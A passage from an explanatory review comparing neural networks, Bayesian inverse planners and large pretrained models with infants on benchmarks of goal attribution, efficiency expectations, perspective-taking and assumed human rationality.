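| Key, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 21.4 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

In the path control, the unexpected ending exactly repeats a path from the earlier trials. In the time control, the efficient and inefficient endings last equally long, so a machine cannot pass by responding to duration. The last three rows split the instrumental-action task by whether the green barrier is absent, present but irrelevant, or blocking the object in one of the two endings.

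The 2022 transformer's scores, like those of the earlier networks, are based on the largest error. When Hein and Diepold instead averaged the error over the whole ending, most scores changed little, but the one for blocking barriers rose to 82.1. Some published comparisons also contain copying errors. Li and colleagues' table gives the 2022 transformer 78.9 on inaccessible goals, although their text and the original paper both give 89.8 for the averaged measure. One table in the IRENE paper lists the model's multi-agent score as 79.4, but 74.9 matches the reported improvement.

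### Efficient paths were easy to learn

Every network scored above 92% on both controls for efficiency. Even the simplest ones therefore pass the wall test, although none of them contains a planner or a rule about effort.

The expectation came from the training episodes, as the theory of meta-learning predicts. Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on every combination of the four kinds of episode. Its average over the three efficiency tests (including the one with inefficient agents) fell from 94.7 to about 56 when it was trained only on episodes in which agents choose between adjacent objects, and to about 88 when it was trained only on episodes in which agents travel to a single object.

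This result modestly supports the scaling view, because it shows that a general learner can acquire the expectation that agents act efficiently from examples. But the training set contained thousands of agents moving efficiently around barriers, all drawn in the same style as the test, so a network could pass by learning that shapes in this world take the shortest open route. Infants applied their expectation to these shapes after eight short videos. If they had learned about agents at all, it was from people and animals that look nothing like the shapes.

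### Goals were harder

The MLP's score of 26.3 on the object-goal task is well below chance. It had learned to predict that agents would return to the same place, which is the mistake Woodward's test is designed to detect. The other two early networks ignored the agent's history and predicted in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the closer object. All three had done well on the training episodes about preferences, but the objects in those episodes were always next to the agent, and the networks did not generalize the preference to objects farther away.

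The early networks also failed to link preferences to particular agents, scoring about 50% on the multi-agent task. Their higher scores on other tasks came largely from simple rules. On the instrumental-action task, they mostly predicted that the agent would go directly to the object, which is correct when there is no barrier but doesn't help determine when the agent needs the key.

Stojnić and colleagues compared these networks with the infants by putting infants' looking times and the networks' surprise on a common scale. They also included an imaginary observer that is always equally surprised by both endings. This observer was closer to the infants than any of the networks were, with a distance of 0.143 compared with 0.297 to 0.492 for the networks. The networks did poorly, but the result also reflects how weak the infants' own preferences were on most tasks. A machine that confidently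 gave the intended answer to every question would also be far from the infants on this measure.

### Did later networks close the gap?

The 2022 transformer made real progress on the object-goal task, getting about 81% correct. To see how, Hein and Diepold removed small patches of the familiarisation trials and measured the effect on its answers. It did almost as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. In 52.6% of cases, the most important patch came from the last two frames of the trial, when the agent arrives at the object. This is encouraging because an observer who infers goals would also pay attention to where an action ends, but the network may have learned only to match the colour and shape next to the agent at the end of one video with something in the next.

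Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, report other errors that suggest shortcuts. On the multi-agent task, the network sometimes drew the familiar agent in its predicted frame although the video showed a new one. In the videos with keys, it predicted the key's position as part of the agent's first step 47% of the time, even though the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been right beside the agent. The network also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end of a video, whether or not the agent had used the key, because in training the barrier was always gone by then. The 2024 transformer made the same mistake. Its score of 21.4 for blocking barriers shows how badly such a rule can fail when the agent has farther to walk.

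Hein and Diepold also trained simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, the goal and the key from the transformer's internal activity. These readings were generally more accurate in deeper layers. The network therefore encoded the positions, but this does not establish that it represented one of these things as something the agent wanted.

IRENE shows a different pattern. It scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task, where every earlier network had been at chance, and 83.5% with blocking barriers. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can bind preferences to specific agents. But it scored 48.5% on the object-goal task, and no combination of training episodes moved that score far from 50%. It is hard to see how a network could bind preferences to specific agents without identifying what each agent prefers.

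An experiment in the IRENE paper suggests an explanation. A version of IRENE trained with only the directional relations between adjacent things had little information about distant barriers and objects. It could no longer predict efficient paths, and scored 31.7 on the path control. But it scored 98.2 on the multi-agent task and 99.7 on the inefficient-agent task, higher than the full network, while remaining at chance on the object-goal task (49.8). A network can evidently score very high on these two tasks without understanding either preferences or efficiency. In the multi-agent task, for example, both endings show an agent going to the object that the first agent avoided, but in one it is the first agent and in the other it is a new one. A network will therefore give the right answer if its prediction error is lower for new agents in general, whatever the reason.

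The instrumental-action task has a similar weakness. When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE only on agents travelling to a single object, its average score on this task rose from 71.5 to about 87, even though it had never seen a key. It had learned to ignore keys and barriers, which gives the right answer on two of the three versions of the task. They point out that a network that has begun to learn what barriers do can score lower than one that has learned nothing about them.

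For these reasons, an average over the whole benchmark is weak evidence of whether a network understands agents. Scoring by pairs also ignores the size of the difference in surprise within each pair. Hein and Diepold's transformer got about a third of the inefficient-agent pairs right, although its average surprise at the two agents was almost the same. Its surprise was slightly but consistently higher for the inefficient agent, probably because its training data contained none. Hein and Diepold consider this result closer to the infants' responses than a high score would be, since Stojnić and colleagues concluded that infants expect efficiency from both kinds of agent. Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, got 85.7% of the same pairs right, and they say it resembles infants most on this task. The infant result is too uncertain to show which network responds more like infants.

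### How much does the planner's success show?

The planner's lowest score on any test was 94.9%, on the path control, where two of the early networks did slightly worse and the third did better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simplified the benchmark's smooth motion into steps on a grid, which loses some precision and may explain some of the planner's errors. The planner outperformed the networks most at working out which object an agent wants and whether the preference belongs to that agent alone, the tasks where the networks were weakest.

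The planner also had advantages unrelated to its theory of agents. The first was that it received exact descriptions of each scene instead of video. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant that first worked out the scene from three-dimensional images performed similarly on another version of the benchmark. IRENE also received scene descriptions from the benchmark's data files, yet it still scored at chance on the object-goal task. Symbolic input alone therefore does not explain the planner's score of 99.7.

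The planner's second advantage was that its designers tuned its surprise ratings on synthetic episodes that resembled the test and included implausible endings. The networks saw only plausible endings, and their surprise was their prediction error. Bortoletto and colleagues left the planner out of their comparison for this reason. Tuning the networks' surprise measures in the same way might have improved their results, particularly where a network got most pairs wrong, as the MLP did on the object-goal task. A score that far below chance shows that the network distinguishes the two endings but ranks them in the wrong order.

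The most serious objection is that the planner and the benchmark share their assumptions. BIB's designers wrote a program in which agents have a favourite object, take short routes to it and use keys to remove barriers. The planner's designers wrote down nearly the same rules and used them in reverse, to infer agents' goals from their actions. Li and colleagues object more generally that structured Bayesian models do well on synthetic tests built with similar priors but may generalise poorly to real scenes. The planner's success shows that these assumptions and Bayes' rule are enough to learn about a new agent from eight trials, but not that the assumptions fit people's behaviour as well as they fit the benchmark's agents.

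The objection also applies to the networks, though less strongly. They learned from episodes that the same program generated, so their high scores on efficient paths also depend on the similarity between training and test. But BIB's designers deliberately made the test layouts unlike the training episodes, and the planner needed no examples to handle the new layouts because its rules apply to every layout.

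The planner also resembles infants less than one might expect from its scores. It got over 98% on the multi-agent, inaccessible-goal and instrumental-action tasks, on which 11-month-olds showed no reliable expectation. This is a strength if the aim is to build a machine with good judgement about agents, but a problem if the aim is to explain what infants know, because a good model of infants should also fail the tasks they fail.

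A defender of the planner could reply that infants reason the same way but lack some facts the planner was given, such as what the key does. Researchers could test this by deleting the planner's rule about keys and checking whether it then fails as infants do while still passing the other tasks. They could also show infants what the key does before the test. If the infants then passed, this would suggest that they had the right theory of agents and lacked only a fact about keys.

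### The AGENT benchmark

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues published another benchmark, *AGENT*, in 2021. Like BIB, it draws on infant research and tests whether a machine expects agents to have object-based goals and to reach them efficiently. The researchers checked its answers against adults' judgements, not infants'. Unlike BIB, it has no tests with several agents, instrumental actions or agents that behave inefficiently.

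"AGENT: A Benchmark for Core Psychological Reasoning" compares BIPaCK, a planner that combines inverse planning with a physics simulation, with a variant of ToMnet that represents each scene as a graph. It tests generalisation by repeatedly holding back part of the material during training and then testing the systems on that part. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, learned models with few built-in assumptions often failed to generalise as people do on AGENT, while the planner was more successful.

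AGENT supports the same conclusion as BIB, but it is not fully independent evidence. Its planner has the same general design as the one that solved BIB, and two AGENT authors, Dan Gutfreund and Joshua Tenenbaum, also worked on that planner. Gandhi and colleagues, who made BIB, consider AGENT's generalisation tests easier than their own because the held-back material differs only slightly from the training material. Networks that imitate agents' actions did better on AGENT than on BIB, which is consistent with that view. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but they found no released code for the benchmark or the models and could not reproduce the results from the paper. They knew of no other group that had used AGENT.

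### Adding helpers and false beliefs

BIB tests only part of theory of mind, because its agents always know where everything is and never interact. Li and colleagues added eight tasks on belief, affiliation and helping, with 1,000 episodes each, and 12 new kinds of training episode.

The false-belief task is a two-room version of the Sally-Anne task, in which an agent should return to the room where it last saw an object. In the true-belief version, the agent watches a second agent move the object and should go to the new room. Li and colleagues' transformer got 97.5% of the true-belief pairs right and 2.4% of the false-belief pairs. Either score alone would be misleading, but together they show that the network predicted the agent would go wherever the object really was, regardless of what the agent had seen.

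ToMnet did much better on its own version of the test after training on many agents with limited sight, while the transformer had far less opportunity to learn how limited vision affects behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that the transformer may not have learned that the grey blocks in the videos hide things from the agent. If so, it failed at perception, and the result doesn't show whether it can reason about beliefs.

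In the helping task, one agent removes a barrier so that another can reach its goal, while a third does nothing. The agent that was helped should then approach its helper. In the hindering task, one agent uses a barrier to block another, and the blocked agent should later approach the bystander instead. The transformer scored 60.7 on the helping task and 58.3 on the hindering task. Li and colleagues found cases in its predicted frames where it seemed to identify the right agent but drew the approach from the wrong direction, one that was more common in its training episodes. A pixel-based measure would count that as an error even if the network had correctly identified who helped whom.

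Another pair of tasks tests whether a machine can tell an agent from an ordinary object. A shape either starts moving by itself or moves only after a spinning device hits it, and then it touches one of two other objects. The machine should attribute a goal only to a shape that moves by itself. The transformer scored 40.8 when the shape was an agent and 53.5 when it was not, which gives no evidence that it distinguished the two. Even newborns attend to self-propelled motion, and the planners don't have to make this distinction because their designers specify which shape is the agent.

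Li and colleagues did not run the planner on the eight new tasks, because it predicts the behaviour of one agent at a time and depends on knowledge specific to each task. Someone would first have to define helping, hindering and being mistaken about where an object is. The network could attempt all eight tasks without being redesigned, but it mostly failed. Li and colleagues did not test infants on these videos either. The expected answers come from earlier experiments with other materials, and the original BIB results show that infants do not always respond to simple shapes as those experiments would suggest.

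### Why these tests say little about scale

The scaling view is about learners with enough suitable data, but BIB's training set is neither large nor varied. Its 28,000 episodes contain four kinds of behaviour, all generated by one program. The networks are also small. Hein and Diepold's transformer has about 772,000 parameters and the two early action-predicting networks have just under a million each, while large pretrained models have billions.

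The training set also lacks the information needed for some tasks. All of its agents are efficient, which in Ortega and colleagues' analysis amounts to giving inefficient agents a prior probability of zero. A network's response to an inefficient agent therefore depends on incidental details of its design, which helps explain why scores on the inefficient-agent task range from 34 to 86 among networks that all learned the efficient paths. The planner's designers gave it a range of possible efficiencies before it saw any episodes.

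A proper test of the scaling view would train larger networks on more varied data and check whether the errors about goals shrink. None of these studies did that. The closest is Bortoletto and colleagues' comparison of training combinations, but it used only four kinds of episode, too few to reveal a trend. IRENE usually did best when trained on all four, though leaving out the episodes with keys barely changed its overall average (75.1, compared with 75.4).

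The results are evidence against the narrower claim that a general network can learn to understand goals as infants do from only tens of thousands of clips of efficient, consistent agents. Six networks of different designs learned from these clips, and none came close to the planner on both the object-goal and the multi-agent tasks. If a designer has only a small, narrow dataset but knows how the agents in it behave, building in that knowledge works much better.

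The comparison with infants is also uneven, because each side had experience the other lacked. The networks saw thousands of videos of shapes on a grid, while infants saw eight for each task. But the infants had also spent 11 months watching people, handling objects and, in many cases, learning to crawl, and the networks began with almost no other experience. Gandhi and colleagues add that nobody knows whether infants would do better on the harder tasks if they watched the training videos first. A network pretrained on large amounts of ordinary video, and then shown only BIB's eight familiarisation trials, would have experience much more like an infant's.

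## Do models trained on web-scale data acquire the expectation?

Large pretrained models can often work out what someone in a picture wants, and language models from 2024 expected people to choose more rationally than they do. Nobody built a planner into these models, so a general learner can evidently acquire something like a rational-agent prior from data, as the scaling view predicts. But people wrote much of that data, and they constantly explain one another's behaviour in terms of goals and reasons. It is much less clear that a learner could acquire the expectation by watching what agents do, as an infant would have to.

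### Where CoreCognition places goals

Multimodal models score poorly on abilities that develop early in children, which at first sight counts against the scaling view. Li and colleagues (not the group that extended BIB) reported these scores in 2025 using a benchmark called CoreCognition, which orders the abilities by Jean Piaget's theory of child development. The first stage, which lasts until about age two, includes knowing that a hidden object still exists. Seeing a scene from another person's viewpoint comes later. The last stage begins at 11 or 12 and includes tool use, mechanical reasoning and intentionality (seeing what others want).

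To measure the effect of scale, the researchers fitted a straight line relating model size to accuracy for each ability. Accuracy rose significantly less with size for seven of the nine earlier-stage abilities than for the last-stage abilities. Accuracy at taking another person's viewpoint fell as model size increased.

However, the models did well on intentionality. The table shows the percentage accuracy of five models, and the last column gives their average across the five abilities of Piaget's first stage.

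| | Intentionality | Perspective-taking | Five earliest abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 92.0 | 83.8 |
| o1 (2024) | 87.5 | 55.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 85.2 | 43.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 81.0 | 31.0 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 80.5 | 28.9 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 73.8 | 34.8 | 61.2 |

Two of OpenAI's models, o1 and GPT-4o, scored higher than people. But people agreed with the official answers only 82% of the time, and some of the questions may have had more than one reasonable answer, so the higher scores don't show that the models understand intentions better.

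Li and colleagues report scores for 30 models, 23 of which scored between 52% and 88% on intentionality. The other seven, including InternVL3 and QVQ, are listed at only 24% to 35%, but these low scores are probably a mistake in the printed table. These seven models have much higher scores on perspective-taking than on intentionality, while every other model shows the reverse, and Li and colleagues describe performance on intentionality as close to the ceiling. The columns for the seven models may be in the wrong order.

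It is also doubtful that intentionality belongs among the late abilities. Li and colleagues put it there because they think children fully understand other people's intentions only at around age 12, but the three works they cite for this age are about false beliefs. Their example of intentionality is seeing someone reach for a cup and understanding that she wants to drink. Six-month-olds do something similar in Woodward's test when they treat a reach as directed at a particular toy. Judged by the age at which infants first attribute goals, intentionality is an early ability, and models do well on it.

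Moving intentionality to the early group would barely change the overall result. GPT-4o averaged 71% on the five earliest abilities and 87% on the three latest, and the move would make these averages 73% and 87%. The result therefore depends on how models handle objects, space and viewpoint, and is not evidence that large models lack a concept of goals.

The scores don't show that the models share infants' expectations either. Li and colleagues made their questions harder than psychologists' tasks for young children because they reasoned that the models know as much as educated adults. A model could answer a question about an awkward moment between coworkers and still fail to predict that a shape will take a straight path once a wall is removed.

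### Altered pictures and better prompts

A model may also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues tested for this with 45 pairs of images in which a small alteration reverses the correct answer. In one picture, a bridge runs out over the sea and appears to narrow, although its width is constant. In the altered version, the bridge actually narrows, but GPT-4o still described the narrowing as an illusion. It had apparently learned what people usually say about such pictures and repeated it without checking this one.

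Most models scored above chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did about equally well on both. Some of the largest and best models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures and badly on the altered ones.

The researchers report these results for all the pairs together, so we can't tell whether models use similar shortcuts when they judge intentions. This would be easy to test. A woman lifting a cup usually wants to drink, so an altered picture could show her emptying it over a plant. A model that still answered "she wants to drink" would be relying on the cup and ignoring the action.

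Another of their results makes the deficits look less fundamental. They tried several ways of wording the prompt, and most made no difference, but accuracy rose by more than 6% when the prompt briefly described the concept behind the question. Such a description can only help a model use what it has already learned, since it can't teach the model that objects persist or that people have goals. In slides about the study, Li and colleagues raise the possibility that pretraining does produce core knowledge, but in a form that is hard to retrieve. They leave open whether the deficits come from the models' design, data or training objective. Only a problem with the design would be strong evidence against the view that these abilities can be learned from data.

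### Knowing what people want but not what they see

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, also examines the gap between intentionality and perspective-taking in CoreCognition. It tested 37 multimodal models on two sets of questions, IntentBench and PerspectBench. The study shares several authors with CoreCognition and uses parts of the same benchmark, so it isn't independent confirmation.

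IntentBench has 100 questions, each with one picture, usually of an ambiguous real-life social situation. PerspectBench has 241 questions adapted from Piaget's Three Mountains task, in which a child looks at a model of three mountains and picks the photograph showing what someone on another side would see. Four-year-olds usually pick their own view, and children become reliable only at seven or eight. PerspectBench replaces the mountains with three or four cans and the other observer with a doll.

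Every model scored above chance (25%) on IntentBench, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, but no model scored above chance (29%) on PerspectBench. Larger models did better on IntentBench, where size accounted for 28% of the variation in accuracy. On PerspectBench, size accounted for less than 2%, and larger models tended to do slightly worse.

The models scored significantly below chance, which suggests that they systematically picked some wrong answer. If they had been unable to make out the cans, they would have had to guess and would have scored around chance. Gao and colleagues argue that the models chose their own view, a mistake four-year-olds make. This explanation is reasonable, but the weakness has not proved to be a fixed limit. In CoreCognition, o1 reached 55% on perspective-taking, and GPT-4o did better than it had on PerspectBench, although the two studies may have scored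 answers differently.

Gao and colleagues explain the gap with two theories of how people understand one another. In one, people use general knowledge of how minds and behaviour are related, and in the other, they simulate the other person's situation. Working out the doll's view seems to require simulation, because the observer has to rotate the scene mentally. If models cannot simulate but still succeed on IntentBench, general knowledge must be enough to work out what someone wants.

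IntentBench may not require even general knowledge of minds. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can often infer an intention from associations between a setting and the actions that usually occur in it. A person running towards a bus with its doors open probably wants to catch it, and a model could learn this from captions without considering what the person believes or what other routes were available. They also worry that pictures like those in IntentBench are common in training data, while pictures of cans and dolls are rare. If so, the gap might reflect familiarity more than any difference between knowing and simulating.

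The paper reports almost no correlation (0.03) between models' scores on the two tests and concludes that the two abilities are largely independent. But when every model does very badly on one test, scores on that test vary little, so the correlation would probably be near zero even if the abilities were related.

Both groups say that children understand intentions later than viewpoints, but this is true only of sophisticated reasoning about intentions. Children pass Woodward's test of understanding goals some seven years before they pass the Three Mountains test of understanding viewpoints. On this comparison, the models' strength on goals and weakness on viewpoints would match the order in which children develop simple versions of these abilities.

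The weakness still matters for inferring goals outside a picture quiz, because an observer who can't work out what someone sees may think they prefer a longer route when they just don't know about the shortcut. More recent results suggest that perception remains a problem. In January 2026, *BabyVision*, a benchmark of 388 questions about visual skills that children develop early, found that multimodal models still did substantially worse than people (*BabyVision*, 2026). A model that misperceives a simple scene may fail a test about goals however much it knows about agents.

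### Language models expect people to be rational

Researchers can avoid problems of perception by describing a choice in words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* to find out what language models expect of people. Their team is separate from the researchers of the same name who study infants.

The researchers first asked models to predict what a person would do in 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so this gamble is worth $6 and a person who maximises expected value will take it. Many people would choose the certain $5 instead.

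The next table shows results for models that reasoned step by step before answering. The left column gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the choice with the highest expected value, and the right column gives the correlation between its predictions and people's actual choices. All the models date from 2024, when Liu and colleagues first posted the study.

| Model | Highest expected value | People's choices |
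|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the highest expected value, so every model overestimated how rational people are. The more capable models generally overestimated it by more.

The assumption of rationality helped somewhat. Four of the models also answered without reasoning first. Reasoning made the predictions of all four correlate better with people's choices, but in three it also increased the average squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In terms of Boltzmann rationality, these models behaved as though β was too high. Part of the increase in error comes from the method, because the researchers used a single yes-or-no prediction for each problem when the models reasoned, but averaged many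 answers for most models when they did not.

Lowering β would not fix all of these errors. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and avoid them when the chance is moderate or large. Someone may prefer a lottery ticket to a sum of money slightly larger than the ticket's expected value. An observer with a low β would predict that she picks the ticket almost half the time, but no value of β would make the observer predict that she usually picks it.

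These results may reveal what the models assume about people, or only that a model that reasons step by step tends to do the arithmetic. Without reasoning, the predictions were only weakly related to expected value, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely. When GPT-4o was asked to choose for itself, its choices were also highly rational, with a correlation of 0.90. It could have predicted other people's choices by solving the problem and assuming that they would reach the same answer.

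But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational choices than it did for humans. At least part of its assumption of rationality was therefore specific to humans. Oddly, its predictions for monkeys were closer to actual human choices than its predictions for humans were.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, which is what inverse planning does. They used 47 observations from a 2017 psychology study in which someone chooses one set of objects from several and an observer judges what that person likes. For example, choosing one chocolate over a bag of five other sweets would be stronger evidence of a taste for chocolate than choosing it over a single toffee. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.95 with those of a rational model and at 0.97 with those of people. Without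 such reasoning, Llama 3 8B's judgements correlated at only 0.20 with those of the rational model.

People make the same mistake. They often choose irrationally but interpret other people's choices as rational. GPT-4o had therefore learned to interpret choices much as people do, which is different from learning how people choose.

This is the best evidence here that a rational-agent prior can come from training data and can be too strong. It differs from the infant experiments, which are about movement. Expecting someone to calculate the value of a gamble is much more demanding than expecting her to take the shortest open route, and a learner could have one expectation without the other.

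### Do newer models still expect this?

Studies from 2026 cover much newer models but mostly examine the models' own choices. According to *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering maximise expected gains when they have no other instructions. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) tested several families of language models on a wide range of experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but they often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities.

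In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat and others as a practical necessity. Like people, all of the models chose the better product more often when the purchase was framed as a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so.

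Sun and colleagues tested a theory that attributes this effect in people to a shift of attention. Someone buying jam as a treat cares more about its quality and less about its price. The researchers could check for this shift in ten of the models, but not in GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not provide the necessary probabilities. Only 26% of the model and prompt-type combinations showed both changes. The models made similar choices to people, but apparently for different reasons. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made them less sensitive to context.

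None of these three results shows what a model expects other people to do. If a model predicts other people by working out what it would do itself, then more humanlike choices should lead to more accurate predictions. GPT-4o's choices and predictions were similarly rational, which is consistent with it predicting people this way but doesn't prove it. To find out whether GPT 5.4 still overestimates people's rationality, researchers would have to ask it to predict which gambles people choose, as Liu and colleagues did with the 2024 models.

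### What a correct answer leaves open

A model trained on web data may have already seen some of the test material, along with discussions of what it means. The Sally-Anne task appears in many textbooks and articles, usually with the correct answer and an explanation of why it is correct. The pictures in CoreCognition come partly from the internet and public datasets, and IntentBench includes cartoons of the kind used in published infant experiments.

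Researchers can reduce the problem of memorisation with altered pictures, like the tapering bridge, or with new stories that a program generates for each test. A model's errors can also help show whether it memorised the answers. If GPT-4o had memorised the dataset of gambles, its predictions should have been close to people's real choices. They were much closer to the choices that maximise expected value, so memorisation can't explain why it predicted that people would be so rational. Its agreement with people's judgements about preferences is harder to interpret, because the study that supplied those judgements had been public for years.

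Even when the test questions are new, a language model has had help that infants don't get. Web text contains many sentences like "she went round the back because the gate was locked". These sentences state the goal, the obstacle and the connection between them, so a model can learn the expectation of efficiency from people who already have it. ToMnet, by contrast, was trained only on records of where agents moved.

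The gambling results seem to fit a learner that relied on such explanations. GPT-4o agreed closely with the way people *interpret* choices (0.97) and much less with the way people *make* them (0.61). A network that had learned mainly from records of behaviour should have predicted behaviour better. But the results could have other causes. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text that models train on, which would make people seem more rational than they are. GPT-4o may also have calculated expected values because its training rewarded it for solving problems correctly.

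Learning from explanations is still learning from data, so it supports the claim that engineers don't have to program the expectation in, but it can't show that infants learn the expectation too. If people explain behaviour in terms of goals because evolution gave them a principle about agents, a model trained on their explanations would acquire that principle indirectly. Three-month-olds also can't understand verbal explanations, so they couldn't learn the expectation this way.

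Test questions also supply some of what an observer would otherwise have to work out. Asking what the woman in a picture wants identifies her as the agent and implies that she has a goal. Multiple-choice options then list a few possible goals, much as the designer of an inverse planner does. An infant watching a shape move across a screen has to identify the agent, attribute a goal to it, and come up with the possible goals unprompted. A model could therefore be good at choosing between goal-based explanations without expecting anything in particular of an agent it sees.

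The question format can also make models look worse than they are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions require language, counting and object recognition as well as the ability they are meant to test. A model might expect an agent to take a direct path but still answer incorrectly because it misread the question.

Researchers can give video models a test more like the one they give infants, using prediction error as the measure of surprise. But this measure has its own problems, which Xu and Cai (2026) found in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* using physically impossible events. Researchers usually average a model's error over the whole picture, then compare the results for a possible video and an impossible one. Xu and Cai also measured the error at just the place and time where the impossible event became visible.

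Early in one model's training, the overall average and the local measure of surprise disagreed on 43 of 150 video pairs. In 19 of these, the model passed on the overall average although its surprise was no higher where the impossible event happened. In the other 24, its surprise was higher there, but errors elsewhere in the picture hid this in the average. The model got fewer than half of the 150 pairs right on either measure, with 66 on the overall average and 71 on the local one.

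In a test about goals, a video model might likewise have a larger error when an agent takes a needless curve because the curve covers more of the background or lasts longer. A researcher who looked only at the average error might conclude that the model had acquired an expectation of efficiency. Measuring the error around the agent as it turns off the direct path would help rule this out.

### Training on what children see

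Video recorded from a child's viewpoint avoids some of these problems because it contains far fewer written explanations and is much closer to an infant's experience. Two widely used collections are SAYCam, which has about 472 hours from head cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months, and BabyView, which has about 868 hours from children aged 6 to 36 months.

Much of the work with these recordings is about language. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) reports that earlier models showed promise at learning words from SAYCam, but mostly from one child's recordings, because there were few transcripts of the others. Automatic transcription gave the researchers seven times as much data and let them repeat the experiments for each of the three children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) added ten tasks based on the NIH Baby Toolbox, an assessment for young children released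 in February 2025.

The results for language have been mixed. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of video, including recordings from cameras worn by infants and adults. They tested the models' vocabulary, grammar and ability to connect words to visual input. Current methods worked when words closely matched the pictures, as in the captioned images that researchers usually train on. They failed to make good use of everyday recordings, in which people often talk about things that are out of view, although children learn well from this kind of experience.

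To study physical events with child-scale video, Xu and Cai trained V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting an abstract summary of the next part of a video, on BabyView. They compared it with a version trained on SAYCam and two larger versions trained on millions of ordinary videos. The SAYCam version got about 80% of the object-continuity pairs right when its error was averaged over the whole picture, but only 54% when the error was measured where the violation occurred. The same change raised one of the larger versions from about 68% to 73%. All four versions scored below 50% on both measures when tested on whether moving objects keep their direction.

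The BabyView model became more confident in its correct local judgements as training went on, but its accuracy improved only modestly. Scale could explain this, since the largest comparison model was a much bigger network and saw about 150 times as many clips. Alternatively, V-JEPA may need some built-in assumption about objects. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

These experiments tested words, grammar and the behaviour of objects, but not whether a model trained on a child's view of the world expects a person to reach for the same toy after it moves, or to stop taking a detour once a barrier is gone. Success on the physical tests would not answer this, because a needless detour is physically possible.

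Recordings from a child's head camera also leave out what the child was trying to do with the hands they show, so a network trained on them would not get whatever infants gain from acting on purpose. Both collections start at six months, and by that age infants already expect a cartoon ball to move efficiently. If an infant is awake for ten hours a day, the collections miss her first 1,800 or so waking hours, roughly twice the length of BabyView.

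## Is there a workable middle position?

Two approaches that fall between a complete built-in planner and a network with no built-in assumptions about agents have worked in small tests. One is to build in a small bias, such as a tendency to pick out one kind of event, and let the machine learn the rest. Such biases have helped machines find agents and predict which object an agent will approach, but these experiments did not test whether agents take efficient routes. The other approach is to keep the planner and use a language model to supply the facts about each situation. These combined systems clearly beat models such as GPT-4o working alone, though the gap was narrower in one comparison with a stronger reasoning model.

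### A bias towards things that move other things

Infants have to recognise a reaching hand before they can work out what it is reaching for. This is hard because a hand is a small part of most scenes and looks different with every grip. In *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) asked what a learner would need to pick out hands in ordinary video without labels. They proposed a bias towards "mover events", in which a moving object touches a still one and moves or changes it.

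Their program divides each frame into small squares. It registers a mover event when a square has been still for at least two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the square then stays still for another two seconds but looks different. A hand picking up a cup fits this pattern, but a person walking past does not, because the square looks the same afterwards. The detector needs only motion and change within these squares, so it avoids the hidden work Lake and colleagues warned about, which is separating the objects.

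The researchers used about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling things. About 65% of the places where the program registered an event contained a hand. The researchers trained a standard image classifier on those places, and 97% of its detections were correct. But it found only 2% of all the hands, mostly ones gripping objects. To find more, the program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds, which provided views of other poses, and learned where hands usually are relative to the face and arms. After three rounds, it did nearly as well as a version trained on hands that people had labelled.

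Mover events also helped the program learn where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they pick it up, so the program took the direction from the face to each event as the probable direction of gaze. For a new face, it averaged the directions linked to the ten most similar faces in its training data. Its accuracy on people who were not in that data approached that of two human observers.

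More general cues did much worse at finding hands. Among the 2,500 best candidates from each method, hands made up 64.7% for mover events, 16.8% for motion in general, and less than 2% for three methods designed to find striking regions, likely objects or features typical of people. These three methods date from 2010 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a large modern network could learn without the bias.

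Ullman and colleagues made another comparison that is relevant to the mittens experiments. They trained a detector on video of a person's own hands, filmed from near the head. When they tested it on other people handling objects, less than 5% of its detections were correct at best. This suggests that seeing one's own hands is a poor way to learn what other people's hands look like. It does not show whether *using* one's hands helps an infant understand reaching, because the detector learned only from video.

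Besides the one bias, the researchers gave the system a ready-made face detector, a way of tracking moving patches and a method for relating hands to other body parts. They describe the detection of mover events as "innate or early-learned", and leave open whether infants acquire it from some even simpler ability. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* therefore only partly supports the core-knowledge view. Something specific to agents guides the learning, but it is much less than a concept of an agent, and it might be learned.

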